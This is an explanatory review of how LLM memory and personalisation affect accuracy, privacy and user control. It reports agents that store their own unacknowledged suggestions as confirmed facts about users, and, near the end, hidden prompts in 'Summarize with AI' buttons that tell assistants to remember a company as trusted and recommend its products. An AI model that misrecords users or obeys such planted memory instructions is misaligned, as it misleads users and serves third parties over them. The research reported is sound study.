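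### How a profile can make a factual answer wrong

A remembered belief can change a model's answer to a factual question. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), the user's stored memory favours the popular claim that Albert Einstein defined insanity as doing the same thing repeatedly and expecting different results, and the model then gets the source of the quotation wrong. A style preference can also cause errors. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) reports that a preference for concise answers can cut out reasoning that a complex question needs. But in *Who's Asking?* (2025), user profiles on the same topic as the question could improve factual answers, while unrelated details tended to reduce accuracy.

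Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, define a personalisation-induced hallucination as a case where

M(x) is correct but M(x, P) is wrong

so that the information about the user turns a right answer into a wrong one. Their benchmark, PFQABench, has 500 general-knowledge questions and 500 that can be answered only from a user's history. For each user, the researchers chose a general-knowledge question that resembled the user's past conversations but couldn't be answered from them.

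They also developed a remedy called FPPS, which has three versions. The table shows the percentage of answers that an LLM judge marked correct, with and without the version that performed best overall.

| Model and user information | General knowledge | With FPPS | Questions about the user | With FPPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, profile and one past chat | 17.2 | 75.2 | 47.2 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrieved history | 8.8 | 80.4 | 35.6 | 34.8 |
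| Qwen2.5 7B, profile and one past chat | 27.6 | 84.4 | 44.0 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrieved history | 40.4 | 79.2 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, profile and one past chat | 24.0 | 81.2 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, retrieved history | 30.0 | 80.0 | 38.8 | 36.0 |

FPPS works on the model's internal state, the numbers it calculates while processing the prompt. A small detector reads this state at one of the model's later layers and estimates the risk that the user's history is distorting the answer. If the risk is high, FPPS subtracts the change that the history caused:

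new state = h(x, P) − [h(x, P) − h(x)] = h(x)

Here h(x, P) is the state with the user's information and h(x) is the state without it. The subtraction makes the model continue from that layer as if it had no history. When the risk is lower, FPPS only nudges the state, either towards general knowledge or towards the user's history. With a profile and one past chat, nudging alone raised Llama's general-knowledge score only from 17.2% to 20.8%. Most of the benefit came from detecting when to ignore the history.

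That may be harder in ordinary use. The benchmark took its general-knowledge questions and its personal questions from different datasets, so the detector may have learned partly to tell the datasets apart. Tom's question about running requires both medical knowledge and his own history. FPPS also needs access to the model's internal state, so only the company that runs a closed model could add it.

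The very low scores without FPPS probably exaggerate the danger. Sun and colleagues selected questions likely to confuse the models, and their prompts told the models to answer from the chat history or a summary of it, neither of which contained the answer. In the 13-model study of personalisation's hidden costs, irrelevant personal details lowered accuracy on standard tests only slightly. But personalised health summaries in RELAY also scored lower for factuality, so the problem isn't confined to trick questions.

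Sun and colleagues also simulated the effect on learning, using small models instead of human students. These students questioned larger models, which acted as teachers, about facts the small models lacked. The students' final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average when the teacher had a user's history. But the ordinary teacher was prompted to be factual and explain things step by step to a beginner, while the personalised teacher was prompted to answer concisely from the history. This difference could explain much of the result.

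### What ChatGPT stores about its users

Users can't judge whether a profile deserves their trust if they don't know what it contains. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 80 people obtained their ChatGPT records under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them. The records contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the participants.

ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request, much as *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some worded differently. Even so, ChatGPT adds to most people's profiles without being asked.

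GPT-4o classified 52% of the entries as containing psychological information. This category includes any preference, goal or intention, so the entries in it often weren't very intimate. Desires appeared in 73% of them. But some were very personal, such as those about a user's loneliness or fear of failure. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT shouldn't store sensitive information unless the user asked.

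The abstract also describes 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users had said, but in the analysis this figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appeared in the user's history, which included earlier memories. On average, 47% of an entry's words appeared in the message that triggered it. A better measure comes from an LLM judge, which rated 77% of the entries as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files that the judge couldn't see.

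An entry can also reflect a user's words and still be wrong about the user. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That is probably true, but the same kind of inference put the gluten-free diet in Tom's profile. His entry would score well on word overlap because he wrote "gluten-free".

An assistant's memory can also record the assistant's own ideas as the user's. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, with proposals the user had never acknowledged. Of the proposals the agents kept in memory, 86% to 100% appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user. For example, if an assistant suggested that Tom enter a 5-kilometre race and he didn't reply, it might later treat the race as his plan.

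### What users gain from being remembered

Personalisation also has real benefits. In APeB, a shopper's own history helped models identify which product the shopper had bought. In RELAY, readers did slightly better on comprehension tests with personalised summaries, though not necessarily because of the tailoring. Memory also saves people from repeating themselves. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), one participant valued not having to "start from scratch each time", and another felt heard because the chatbot knew their "backstory".

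Participants in that study felt less protected when a chatbot had memory, but they expected more from it. They expected less help from a chatbot that processed everything on their own device. For many people, then, more privacy means less usefulness, and the balance depends on the information. The entry about Tom's knee is sensitive health data, but it makes the advice on running safe. The entry about a gluten-free diet doesn't benefit him, so he needs to be able to remove it without losing the one about his knee.

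### Can users see and change their profiles?

ChatGPT lets users do this to some extent. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes these controls, which vary by plan and region:

| What Tom wants to do | Control | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| See what ChatGPT remembers | The memory summary | It may leave out details |
| Find out what personalised an answer | Sources listed under the answer | They may not show every influence |
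| Stop ChatGPT mentioning his knee | "Don't mention this again" | The original information remains |
| Remove his knee from memory | Delete the saved memory and the chat it came from | Copies may remain in other chats, files or connected apps |
| Ask a question without personalisation | An unpersonalised temporary chat | He has to choose this before starting |

Deletion is the easiest to get wrong. To remove the record of his knee operation, Tom has to delete both the chat that mentions it and any separate saved memory. Even then, OpenAI may keep logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT can create new memories from them if he turns it on again.

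There is little independent evidence on how well such controls work. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports a July 2025 test by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation. Assistants sometimes deleted memories when asked, but deleted memories could resurface. The test is more than a year old and would need repeating on current systems.

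Separate memory systems often have difficulty forgetting information when asked. *Reglos* (2026) tested several on PersonaMem-v2 questions in which the user had asked the system to forget something. Mem0 answered 11.8% correctly, EverOS 42.8% and MemOS 61.3%. The paper's own system, designed partly for this problem, reached 78.1%. These figures don't measure how often ChatGPT or another commercial assistant fails to forget.

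Other people can also try to alter what an assistant remembers about a user. CJR reports that Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts were instructions for assistants to remember a company as a trusted source or recommend its products first. If one worked, the user would have to notice the new memory entry before they could delete it.

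A user can also avoid creating a sensitive memory. Dash and colleagues trained models to rephrase questions to reveal less about the person asking. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rephrased questions prevented sensitive information from being attributed to the user, in tests on models that imitated ChatGPT's memory, not on ChatGPT itself. Tom could similarly ask how someone should start running after a knee operation. He would get advice that takes the operation into account, but he might have to mention it again next time.
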